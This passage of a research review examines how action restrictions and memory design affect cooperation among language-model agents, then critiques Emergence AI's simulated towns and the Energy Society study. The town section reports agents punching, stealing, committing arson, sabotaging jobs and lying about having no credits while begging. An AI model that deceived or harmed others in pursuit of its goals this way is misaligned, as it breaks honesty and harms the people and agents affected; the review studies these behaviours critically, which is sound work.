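Researchers should report a restricted agent's score both with the graph and without it. The example below shows why. Agent A, from the start of this section, shares, hoards and waits with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Agent B never hoards. It shares with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. The scaffold rejects any attempt to hoard and asks the agent again.

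| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing rate with hoarding blocked | 60% | 60% |
| Sharing rate without the graph | 30% | 60% |
| Blocked attempts per 100 completed actions | 100 | 0 |

With hoarding blocked, the two agents look identical, but counting blocked attempts distinguishes them without a second experiment. For every 100 actions that agent A completes, it makes about 200 attempts, of which 60 are to share, so its sharing rate is the original 30%. This works only if a rejection doesn't change what the model tries next. A run without the graph is still needed to see how the other agents respond when hoarding is possible.

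The right measure depends on how the graph works. If software sets a forbidden action's probability to zero in advance, the agent never attempts it, so researchers should report how much probability the software removed (0.5 for agent A). If the prompt lists only permitted actions, only a run without the list can reveal the model's original preference. For a penalty graph, researchers should report the numbers of warnings, fines and suspensions, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do.

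A random agent in the same graph is a useful baseline. It would share 50% of the time once hoarding is blocked, so a score of 60% is only 10 points above the baseline. If a program ranks the permitted actions, as in the Hanabi study, researchers should also report how well that program does alone. If a graph restricts only some of the agents, they should score the unrestricted agents separately.

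At least one measure should also be independent of the rule that the graph enforces. The agents' payoffs were such a measure in the stag hunt. Customers' surplus would be one in the market, because the governance graph and the collusion tier both rely on concentration and specialisation.

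## How memory length, content and type change cooperation

The scaffold can limit what an agent does with a graph of permitted actions, but it also controls what the agent can remember, which can change a score just as much. A designer can show more or fewer rounds, change which events appear, or sort the records by type. When Yadav and colleagues removed parts of their agents' memory, one model's output rose and another's fell. But this both shortened the memory and changed its content, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

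### Seven models with growing memories

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of agents' memory. They tested seven open models, with three runs per setting. In each run, copies of one model played one of the four games from CoopEval with the same partners for up to 500 rounds. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its long-run total, the 99% chance of another round, and everyone's actions and payoffs in the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The agent reasoned in writing before choosing an action. The chance of another round was higher than CoopEval's 80%, so even a selfish agent had good reason to cooperate.

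With no visible history, most models mostly defected. A single visible round raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to at least 99% for all seven. The table shows what happened between 2 and 80 visible rounds, as the percentage of choices that were cooperative:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
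| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations as "memory cursed" and the other ten as immune. In 15 of the 18, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points. The three smaller falls were all Mistral's, including one of only 3 points in the trust game. In the immune combinations, cooperation stayed near or above 95% with two or more rounds of memory, apart from a dip to 90% for Qwen in the trust game. No model was immune in every game. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest current models may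 behave differently.

CoopEval showed agents the last three rounds when it tested repetition. That is close to the best memory length for many of these models, so repetition might have scored worse if agents had seen more rounds.

The size of the fall depends partly on what counts as cooperation. In the traveler's dilemma, only choosing the highest price, 5, counts. Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, which suggests that both players were choosing 4 in almost every round. On a scale where mutual defection is 0 and full cooperation is 1, its payoff fell from 0.95 to 0.66. Gemma's payoff in the trust game fell further, from 0.77 to 0.20 on the same scale.

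### What the agents wrote

A longer record keeps old defections visible. If a partner defects in round 20, an agent that sees the last two rounds no longer sees that defection by round 23, while an agent that sees the last 80 still sees it in round 100. Any retaliation adds more defections to the record. In one trust game, Gemma switched to cooperation to break a pattern of defection when it could see two rounds, but when it could see 80, it noted that its partner always defected and found no reason to change.

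Liu and colleagues counted words in 378,000 pieces of agents' written reasoning. As the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer in all five models analysed, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" changed by 11% or less in each model. This suggests that agents with longer memories stop considering what they could gain together, rather than becoming more suspicious.

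A second count compared forward-looking words, such as "future" and "reputation", with words about risk and past patterns. At 80 rounds, forward-looking words made up 50% of the matches in immune settings and 34% in cursed settings.

But word counts are a crude measure of reasoning. "Consistently" counts as a word about the past, yet one Llama-4-Scout agent used it to argue for cooperation, because both players had consistently chosen the highest price. "Optimal" counts as cooperative even when an agent calls defection optimal. The counts also can't show whether the reasoning or the decision came first, since an agent that has already decided to defect has less reason to write about trust.

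### Training an agent to look ahead

To test whether forward-looking reasoning affects behaviour, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on about 1,750 examples of it from the public goods game. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the action chosen. With 80 visible rounds, the trained model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game. It also rose in the games not used in training, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game.

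The result shows that this model can cooperate even with a long history. It is weaker evidence that foresight is the cause, because 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and Mistral may just have learned to cooperate. It could also have learned to answer "A0", which is the cooperative action in three of the four games in the published prompts. In the traveler's dilemma the cooperative answer is "A3", so the gain in that game is evidence against this second explanation. But that gain was also the least stable. At some history lengths, the agents still ended up undercutting each other in up to a quarter of the runs.

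A useful control would be to train a second copy on examples in which the agent cooperates without looking ahead. Pairing the trained model with a partner that always defects would also help. An agent that looks ahead should stop cooperating, while one that has only learned to cooperate would continue.

### Replacing the history

Agents might also cooperate less because long prompts are harder to process. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced the oldest ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent. Its last column comes from the main experiment, where agents saw only two real rounds.

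| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 11 | 84 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 13 | 36 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 32 | 97 | 51 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2 | 12 | 88 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 29 | 45 | 38 |

The prompt always contained 80 rounds, so its length can't explain the recovery. A long history can also increase cooperation. Agents in both of the last two columns saw two real rounds, and all five models cooperated more when 78 cooperative rounds came before those two.

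The test both removes bad experiences and adds good ones, so it doesn't show which change matters more. In a variant with the traveler's dilemma, the invented history contained both cooperation and defection, in proportions based on real play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after an all-cooperative history and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral's rate fell from 52% to 29%, while both Llama models stayed at about 100%.

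Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, deleted records from agents' memory instead of replacing them, and cooperation did not recover. Four models from OpenAI and Google each played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. At round 14, the researchers removed the opponent's defections from the agent's memory. Cooperation then fell by 5.1 percentage points, but it also fell by 5.4 points in a control group with an untouched memory, so the deletion had little effect.

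The two experiments are compatible because the agents faced different partners. In Liu and colleagues' study, the partners were copies of the same model and could respond to renewed cooperation. In Monoli and colleagues' study, the opponent kept defecting, so the agent saw new evidence against it every round and defection remained the right choice. False records of cooperation would be dangerous with such an opponent because they would encourage the agent to keep trusting it.

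### Different memories in the same game

To test whether agents with long memories defect only because their partners treat them badly, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the short memory cooperated more in all five models. With Llama-4-Scout, for example, the short-memory agent cooperated 32% of the time and the long-memory agent 4%.

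Some of this gap may come from the game's two roles. In the published results, the second player always has the long memory, and one role in the trust game has much more to gain by defecting. Swapping the players' memory lengths would show how much of the gap comes from the roles.

The public goods game doesn't have this problem, because all three players have the same payoffs. With GPT-OSS-20B, an agent with a short memory cooperated 38% of the time when it played two agents with long memories, which cooperated 5% of the time. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral, 5 for Gemma and close to zero for the two Llama models.

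The researchers also argue that distrust spreads from agents with long memories to the rest of the group. The GPT-OSS-20B results fit this claim, since group cooperation fell from 47% to 28% when one of three agents had a long memory. But the claim doesn't fit the results for Llama-4-Scout, where groups that mixed long and short memories cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups in which every agent had a short memory (83%) or a long one (46%).

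### Removing written reasoning

In the last test, agents gave their action without first writing out their reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game, compared with 7% when it reasoned in writing. Liu and colleagues highlight the most affected game for each model, which makes the effect look larger than it usually was. Across all 28 combinations, increasing the number of visible rounds from 2 to 80 lowered average cooperation from 77% to 50% with written reasoning, and from 75% to 60% without it.

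Written reasoning therefore seems to make the decline worse, but it isn't the only cause. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 91% to 2%. Both GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned internally even though the prompt asked only for an action. In some cases, removing written reasoning lowered cooperation. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, for example, Gemma contributed 53% of the time with written reasoning but never without it.

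### Agents that can move away

The partners in these games were fixed, but in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), agents can change partners by moving. The study placed 100 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a square plane whose opposite edges connect. At each of 500 steps, an agent chooses to cooperate or defect and moves a short distance. It then plays the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within 50 units, and nearer neighbours count for more. Each agent has scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness, and sees its last 0, 1, 2 or 3 encounters with each neighbour.

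| Encounters remembered | Cooperation, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities | Average neighbours, with personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 83% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 14% | 75% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 51% | 2.5 |

With no memory, the agents gathered in large cooperative clusters. When they remembered one encounter, clusters repeatedly formed and broke up. When they remembered three, most agents ended up alone and defecting.

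Agents cooperated most when they had no memory in Hishiki and colleagues' study, but agents without memory mostly defected in Liu and colleagues' study. This is probably because Hishiki and colleagues' agents could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which gave them much the same information as seeing one round did in Liu and colleagues' study.

The simulation also flips 3% of choices at random, so an agent among 18 cooperators has about a 42% chance of facing at least one accidental defection at each step. An agent with no memory can forget the defection a step later, while one with a memory may hold it against the neighbour.

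The decline was much milder without assigned personalities, although that condition had only three runs. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that disagreeable or anxious agents start the distrust and that long memories spread it. In the runs where agents remembered only one encounter, more agreeable agents did cooperate more (a correlation of 0.55).

The tone of sentences about the past, scored from −1 to +1, fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters. In the first 30 steps alone, the same comparison showed a fall from +0.49 to −0.09, so the negative tone wasn't only a reaction to a population that had long since collapsed. But some distrust could have spread in those 30 steps.

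The first version of the study included a second model, Gemma 3. The revised version omits those results until the researchers have validated them further, so the study no longer shows whether the effect depends on the model. Liu and colleagues provide the evidence that it does.

### Longer memory without temptation

Long memory can do harm even in a game where nobody can gain by betraying anyone, as Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, so grudges can't explain all of its harmful effects. Sixteen agents sit on a network, each connected to three others. In each round, two neighbours each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, and again run on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers ran 432 simulations on eight networks, divided into decentralised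 ones, with short paths between agents, and centralised ones, with longer paths and often tight local clusters.

| Network | Interactions remembered | Final matching rate | Rounds until the number of letters settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memory lowered the matching rate in both types of network and left more letters in use. In centralised networks it also made the population settle much faster, but into local groups that used different letters. Longer memory would therefore have looked better in centralised networks if judged only by speed, even though it divided the population soonest there.

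The likely cause is outdated information. The rule that best fitted the agents' choices was to pick the letter that partners had used most often in memory. Suppose an agent's last ten partners chose P six times and then Q four times. With a memory of ten, the agent picks P even though its neighbours have moved to Q, whereas with a memory of two it picks Q. Agents that connected different parts of a network had the most trouble because they kept receiving conflicting signals, and a longer memory made this worse.

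Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then gave 240 of these decisions to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini 95% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 94% of the time. This suggests other models follow a similar rule, although it doesn't show how groups of them would develop.

### One betrayal, stored in two ways

If outdated or one-sided records cause the problem, a designer could organise the memory instead of shortening it. In a typed memory, each record has a declared type, and the scaffold applies different rules to each type.

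Suppose Kate, in a fishery like GovSim's, promises in month 3 to catch 10 tons in month 4 but catches 15. Three other agents complain in the group chat, and John writes in his notes that Kate is greedy. Kate then catches 10 tons in each of months 5 and 6. It is now month 7.

A raw transcript gives John six passages about the betrayal: the promise, the announcement of the catch, three complaints and his own note. It has only two about Kate's later restraint. Nothing marks the difference between what Kate did and what John concluded about her. A typed memory could store the same betrayal as three records:

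| Kind | Record | Rule for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Kate caught 15 tons in month 4 | Show it as a fact, together with her other recent catches |
| Promise | Kate promised to catch 10 tons in month 4 (broken) | Show it when Kate makes a new promise, next to the promises she kept |
| Inference | Kate is greedy (based on the two records above) | Show it as John's guess, and drop it after two months of sustainable catches |

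Under these rules, John sees in month 7 that Kate caught 15, 10 and 10 tons. He sees her broken promise only if she makes another promise, and his old judgment of her character has expired. This memory contains nothing false, unlike the invented histories in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Typed memory can't have a single effect on cooperation, because the rules for showing and expiring memories matter more than the type labels. If Kate overfished every third month, John's suspicion would expire just before she did it again, although he could still spot the pattern in her catches. A design that showed broken promises in every prompt and never let inferences expire would probably make John less forgiving than the raw transcript does.

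### MEMIR

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a typed memory called MEMIR. It addresses two common mistakes in long conversations: confusing what someone said with what the model inferred, and counting several mentions of one thing as several things.

MEMIR stores three main kinds of record. Spans are exact passages from the conversation. Cues, such as names, dates and topics, help the system search its memory. Claims are factual statements that a language model writes from the spans. Every cue and claim must point to at least one supporting span, and only claims can serve as facts in an answer.

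When a question arrives, several searches look for matching records. A record x receives the score

s(x) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of x in a search),

summed over the searches that found it, where k is a constant. If a search finds a span or a cue, MEMIR passes the score to the claims linked to it and discards hits with no linked claim. It then adds up the scores for each claim, reranks the best ones and has a language model choose a few. The answering model receives these claims with their sources and dates, and has instructions to reply that the evidence is insufficient if they don't answer the question.

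In one published example, a conversation contains a plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM. Both match the question, but MEMIR uses the 4 PM claim as direct evidence and keeps the earlier one only for contrast.

The memory system MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100 on BEAM-100K, a test of 400 questions about very long conversations. The best of five other memory systems scored 40.7. MEMIR scored 32.3 on questions about contradictory information, and the next best system scored 20.6. On another test, LoCoMo, a judge model rated MEMIR best on three of four types of question, but it did worse than some other systems on questions that require combining several facts.

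These tests measure question answering. An agent in a social dilemma also has to keep track of changing and contradictory information, so better recall could help it judge a partner. But correctly remembering a betrayal could make the agent either more careful or more likely to retaliate, and the MEMIR results can't show which.

Two features of the design would need attention in a fishery. The support rule requires a claim to cite a passage, but the passage may not prove the claim. "Kate is greedy" could pass by citing her catch of 15 tons, so inferences about motives would need a separate kind of claim. The scoring can also favour events that people talked about a lot. If k is 60, five complaints ranked first to fifth in one search add a total of 0.079 to a claim about the betrayal, while one passage about Kate's later restraint, ranked sixth, adds 0.015. The later steps may correct this,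 but nobody has tested them on such a case.

### Layered memories in simulated societies

Some simulations already separate agents' memory by type. *From Blueprint to Reality* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates older people who propose joint projects and then decide privately whether to keep their commitments. A project succeeds if more than half of the participants keep theirs. Each agent's memory has one layer for events and another for its changing levels of trust and norms about returning favours. These norms start to decay if the agent sees no reciprocity for ten rounds.

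The full simulation produced 15 lasting cooperative pairs. Without the memory module, the number fell by 73%, to about four. This shows that memory mattered, but Ling and colleagues removed both of the module's layers and the process that updates them, so a single layer holding the same information might have worked just as well.

Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, uses structured records in a seven-player version of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and war. After each game, an agent writes lessons, each with a situation and a level of confidence. Before each move, the scaffold retrieves up to eight of them by the score

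0.5 · relevance + 0.3 · recency + 0.2 · confidence.

The weights determine how long an old lesson keeps outranking newer ones. If all three values run from 0 to 1, an old lesson with relevance 0.8, recency 0.1 and confidence 1 scores 0.63. A new one with relevance 0.6, recency 1 and confidence 0.5 scores 0.70 and ranks higher. All the records are lessons, so the memory is structured but not divided into types with their own rules. Chan studied how divination texts given to one player affect the whole game, and did not compare memory designs.

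### Typed records on a graph

*COMEMBENCH*, by Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026), is the closest existing test of types and graphs together. It has 800 workflows in which agents pass results to one another, for example while repairing software. A graph shows which tasks depend on which others. Each required handoff specifies the result's type, its subject, its version and whether it needs verification.

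Zhao and colleagues run each workflow normally, then again with one unsuitable record added to an agent's inputs. The record might be out of date, unverified or about the wrong thing. One score measures how often agents complete a task after receiving what they need, and another measures how often they succeed despite the unsuitable record. The researchers also keep the agents and tools the same and compare six ways of providing memory, including full context, a flat searchable store and three published memory systems. They find that wider access to information can improve progress but weaken protection against unsuitable records.

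The graph in this benchmark records dependencies between tasks and doesn't restrict agents' actions. The agents also share a goal, so none can gain by breaking a promise. The memory systems differ in many ways besides type.

None of the studies covered here compares cooperation scores between agents with typed and untyped memory, and none combines typed memory with a permitted-action graph. Any claim that either design makes agents more cooperative would rest on indirect evidence.

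### Separating type from length and content

A typed memory usually shows an agent fewer records, different records and labels, all at once. To separate these effects, an experiment could turn the same events into one-sentence records and show them in five ways:

| Condition | Records in the prompt | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | all | none |
| Full list with labels | all | correct |
| Selection | those chosen by the rules for each kind | none |
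| Selection with labels | the same selection | correct |
| Shuffled selection | those chosen after shuffling the kinds at random | shuffled |

Neutral records, such as past weather, would pad every prompt to the same length. Comparing the first two conditions would then show the effect of labels alone. Comparing the full list with the unlabelled selection would show the effect of content. Adding labels to the selection would show whether the labels still matter once the rules have chosen the records. If the shuffled version did as well as the correct one, the kinds themselves would contribute nothing.

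Researchers should first test how memory affects single decisions, giving every agent the same history. In a full game, one different choice changes what follows, so the agents would soon be remembering different events. Researchers could then run full games with scripted partners, one that overfishes once by accident and another that overfishes every third month. A good memory would make the agent cooperate more with the first partner without making it easier for the second to exploit. The overall cooperation rate can't measure this, because an agent that always cooperates would score highest even if the second partner exploited it.

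Adding a permitted-action graph would require four groups: typed and untyped memory, each with and without the graph. If typed memory raised cooperation from 40% to 60% without the graph, but only from 80% to 85% with it, the benefit of typing would be 15 points smaller with the graph. This would be plausible if the graph prevents agents from breaking promises, because agents would have few betrayals to remember.

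The designer would also have to keep the two mechanisms separate. The scaffold could use a record of a promise to determine that an agent has entered the *promised* state, where hoarding is forbidden. If only the typed memory contained such records, it would change the agent's permitted actions as well as its knowledge. The scaffold should therefore determine the agent's state in the graph from a separate log that is identical in all four groups.

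## Simulated towns left to run: Emergence World and the Energy Society

Old records can influence agents for as long as a simulation lasts, so a test of a few dozen rounds may miss problems that build up slowly. In 2026 Emergence AI, a New York company, left agents to run simulated towns for 15 days to look for such problems. The company first published results in *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a short report and the source of most figures quoted in the press. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) then gave a fuller account, including the prompts, in *Emergence World*.

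### Staying alive in the town

Five towns each had ten agents and the same map, roles, rules and starting conditions. Four of the towns each ran on a different model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. The fifth used a mix of all four models.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it must go home and spend credits, and it starts with only three. Every few days the agents present their achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch and vote on who deserves more credits. They can also give credits away or steal them, so an agent's survival depends partly on how the others treat it.

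Agents act only by calling tools, and there are more than 120 of them. Some tools work only in certain places, such as research tools in the library and voting in the town hall. Each agent has three memories: a searchable log of events, a diary it writes itself, and a record of its relationships with the other agents.

Any agent can propose a change to the town. A proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it, and the proposer counts as a supporter, so in a town of ten it needs six more votes. The agents can use proposals to amend the constitution, add tools, and create or delete agents.

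| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | a moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | the most votes, close to 55% in favour |
| Grok | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | no votes |

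A crime here is a successful punch, theft or arson.

### Low crime for opposite reasons

The Claude and GPT-5-mini towns had almost the same number of crimes, but all the Claude agents survived and all the GPT-5-mini agents starved. According to *AI社会实验* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, the GPT agents spent their time discussing cooperation while nobody earned a living. The paper by Akkil and colleagues gives little support for this. It reports no votes, 12 public posts and about one declared relationship out of 90 possible, which suggests that the agents barely organised. Whichever account is right, a benchmark that measured only conflict would rate this town nearly as highly as Claude's.

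Crime totals are also misleading for the two violent towns. Gemini's total is almost four times Grok's, but the Grok town lasted only about four days, and both towns had about 46 crimes a day. The crime rate alone can't explain why all the Grok agents died, since all the Gemini agents survived. Agents die only by running out of energy or being voted out, so a punch can't kill directly, although a theft can leave the victim unable to recharge.

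Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible lies, then checked them against the towns' records. They confirmed the most in Claude's town, with 18, compared with 12 in the mixed town, 5 in Gemini's, 4 in Grok's and none in GPT-5-mini's. In almost all of the Claude town's cases, an agent begging for credits said it had none when it did. The count is inflated because a lie told to five neighbours counts five times. Per day, the Claude and Grok towns had similar numbers of confirmed lies, about 1.2 and 1.

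The 98% approval rate in the Claude town, which Emergence AI describes as a sign of rubber-stamping, may also exaggerate how much the agents agreed. Proposals passed automatically once they had six votes besides the proposer's, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes. If voting closed when a proposal passed, up to three agents never had a chance to object.

### Crime as a tool

The designers gave the agents tools for punching, stealing and arson. The tool descriptions call these acts illegal or criminal, and the one for arson reserves the tool for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues explain that the tools exist to create moral dilemmas. The prompt also gives agents a reason to use violence. Each agent must maintain its "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, just before warning that physical violence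 is criminal.

Nothing enforced the prohibitions. Agents could report a crime at the police station, but the report had no effect (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, *Guardrails Between Agents*, 2026).

Some of the assigned characters also invited conflict. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", had instructions to create conflict, including through physical confrontations. Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, was supposed to take what it could, and Flora, a resource strategist, could use its resources to destabilise rivals. In the Grok town, the trouble started when Blackbox punched Anchor. Anchor hit back, and about an hour later Flora stole Anchor's credits.

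The agents in the Grok town got their personalities from the prompt. The first punch came within hours, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. This doesn't fit the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

All five towns used the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why the towns differed. Claude's agents had the same tools and characters as Grok's and committed no crimes. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these models respond differently to a prompt that both encourages and forbids violence. It doesn't show how much crime they would commit without that encouragement. Rerunning the towns with neutral characters, and without violence as a source of influence, would test this.

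### One published run per town

Emergence AI ran each town "several times" but didn't say how many, and it published the results of only one representative run per town. It says the overall outcome was consistent across runs, though the exact figures varied. The ten agents in a town are not ten independent tests, because one agent's attack can set off a series of revenge attacks.

A few runs with the same outcome leave a lot of uncertainty. If a town dies out with probability p, the chance that it dies out in all of n runs is pⁿ. For three runs, that chance is 5% when p is about 0.37, so three collapses out of three don't rule out a town that would survive more often than not. For ten runs, the corresponding value of p is 0.74.

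Hyland-Wood and colleagues at the company CoordX offer the best outside evidence on this problem. Emergence AI has not released its engine, so they rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs. They then ran it 79 times, all with Grok agents, to test their own system for enforcing rules. Their baseline reproduced the original Grok results, which supports that part of the original experiment. But runs with identical rules varied widely, and the team concludes that studies of agent societies need several runs per condition.

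They also found that in one of their four studies, a single agent committed 86% to 100% of all crimes, which they attribute to its prompt. A town's crime total may therefore reflect one character more than the model behind all ten agents.

The choice of models is another limitation. Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, above the cheaper Haiku, while the other three are "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models, although Akkil and colleagues describe all four as matched by cost tier. The Grok version also had reasoning switched off. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

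### Did Claude learn to steal?

Emergence AI's most widely repeated claim is that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft when they lived with other models in the mixed town. The company calls this "normative drift" and concludes that safety is a property of the whole population of agents, not of a single model.

The paper gives little evidence for the part about Claude. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by Kade in a single episode. On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade's assigned character was also a risk-taker. This shows that a Claude agent can retaliate when provoked, but one episode of retaliation isn't evidence of a gradual change in norms.

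The change in Grok's behaviour was much larger. Violations made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, who filled three of the roles, while the 4.6% figure covers all ten.

Only one model played each role in the mixed town, so the effects of role and model are hard to separate. The Gemini agents differed greatly from one another. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual agents, while Anchor committed three. Rerunning the mixed town with the models rotated through the roles would show how much role and model each contribute.

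The violation counts are inconsistent. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 for the mixed town, but the company's first report gives 352. The paper also lists 28 arsons by Flora in one place and 56 in another. These discrepancies are too small to change the contrast with the Claude town, but they make finer comparisons unreliable.

Emergence AI reports that crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Based on this levelling off, the company suggests that mixing models may partly prevent runaway escalation, but fewer agents would commit fewer crimes even if the survivors were no more peaceful.

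### What the press reported

Most news stories copied the crime totals correctly, but several got other details wrong:

- Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, wrote that Claude's agents cast 332 votes in favour of proposals. That is the total number of votes, of which about 325 were in favour. The article also never mentions that all ten Gemini agents survived.
- Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) counted "self-deletion" among the Gemini town's 683 crimes. No agent died in that town. The story refers to Mira, who cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and Huxiu correctly places this in the mixed town.
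- OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary stating that Claude and Gemini both "maintained order". Gemini's town had the most crime of all.
- Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, described the towns as closed environments, although the agents had live news and internet access.

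*AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais, 2026) reported the main figures accurately but repeated the claim about Claude without mentioning that it involved only three violations. The company's first report also omitted that number.

### The Energy Society

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a much smaller world in which thinking itself uses up energy. Its five agents run on different open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each response costs an agent

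C = 0.015 · T · S^α,

where T is the number of tokens it generates, S is the model's size in billions of parameters and α is normally 0.5. A response of 1,000 tokens therefore costs a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units of energy and a 9-billion-parameter model 45.

Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, called jobs. Correct answers pay 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down and can return only if another agent donates some. A run lasts up to 30 rounds, each with the same steps:

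1. The simulator offers 12 jobs.
2. Each agent recommends an action for every agent, including itself.
3. Each agent privately decides whether to try a job, donate energy or do nothing.
4. The simulator carries out the choices, pays the rewards and updates the agents' memories.

Hansen and colleagues compared two goals, maximising one's own energy and maximising the group's total. They tested both goals in the standard version and in five variants that each changed one feature, with five runs per combination and 60 runs in total. Every condition used the same five sets of job samples, so differences in the available jobs can't explain differences between conditions.

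The table shows the average number of rounds each agent stayed active, summed across all five agents. The maximum total is 150. A collision means several agents tried the same job.

| Version | Active rounds, own goal | Active rounds, group goal | Collisions, own goal | Collisions, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 109 | 112 | 12.8 | 8.6 |
| Same token price for all models | 150 | 150 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
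| No discussion | 133 | 143 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| No memory | 117 | 116 | – | – |
| 6 jobs instead of 12 | 106 | 108 | 17.2 | 10.0 |

In the standard version, agents never donated when they were maximising their own energy. With the group goal, one small model spent 29% of its actions on donations, and nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. The largest model stayed active for 10.4 rounds instead of 5.2, but two of the small models now shut down in some runs. In total, the group gained only three active rounds out of 150, because the donations mostly kept inefficient agents running longer at the expense of efficient ones.

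The donation rate also depends on whether anyone needs help. When all models paid the same price per token, no agent shut down and none donated, even with the group goal. The same models with the same instructions would therefore look generous only in the version with unequal prices.

Removing discussion kept agents active for longer because they no longer spent energy on it. Collisions increased, probably in large part because more agents stayed active and competed for the same jobs. Hansen and colleagues take the increase as evidence that discussion helps agents coordinate, but collisions were almost as common in the version with equal token prices, where agents did have discussions and more of them also stayed active. They suggest that agents with plenty of energy may also put less effort into avoiding collisions.

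Without memory, agents chose hard jobs more often (57% of attempts instead of 38% with the individual goal), perhaps because they couldn't see their earlier failures. In the last variant, agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times, and only with the individual goal. Sabotage took up a turn, so agents may have avoided it more because they would lose a chance to earn energy than because they were reluctant to do harm.

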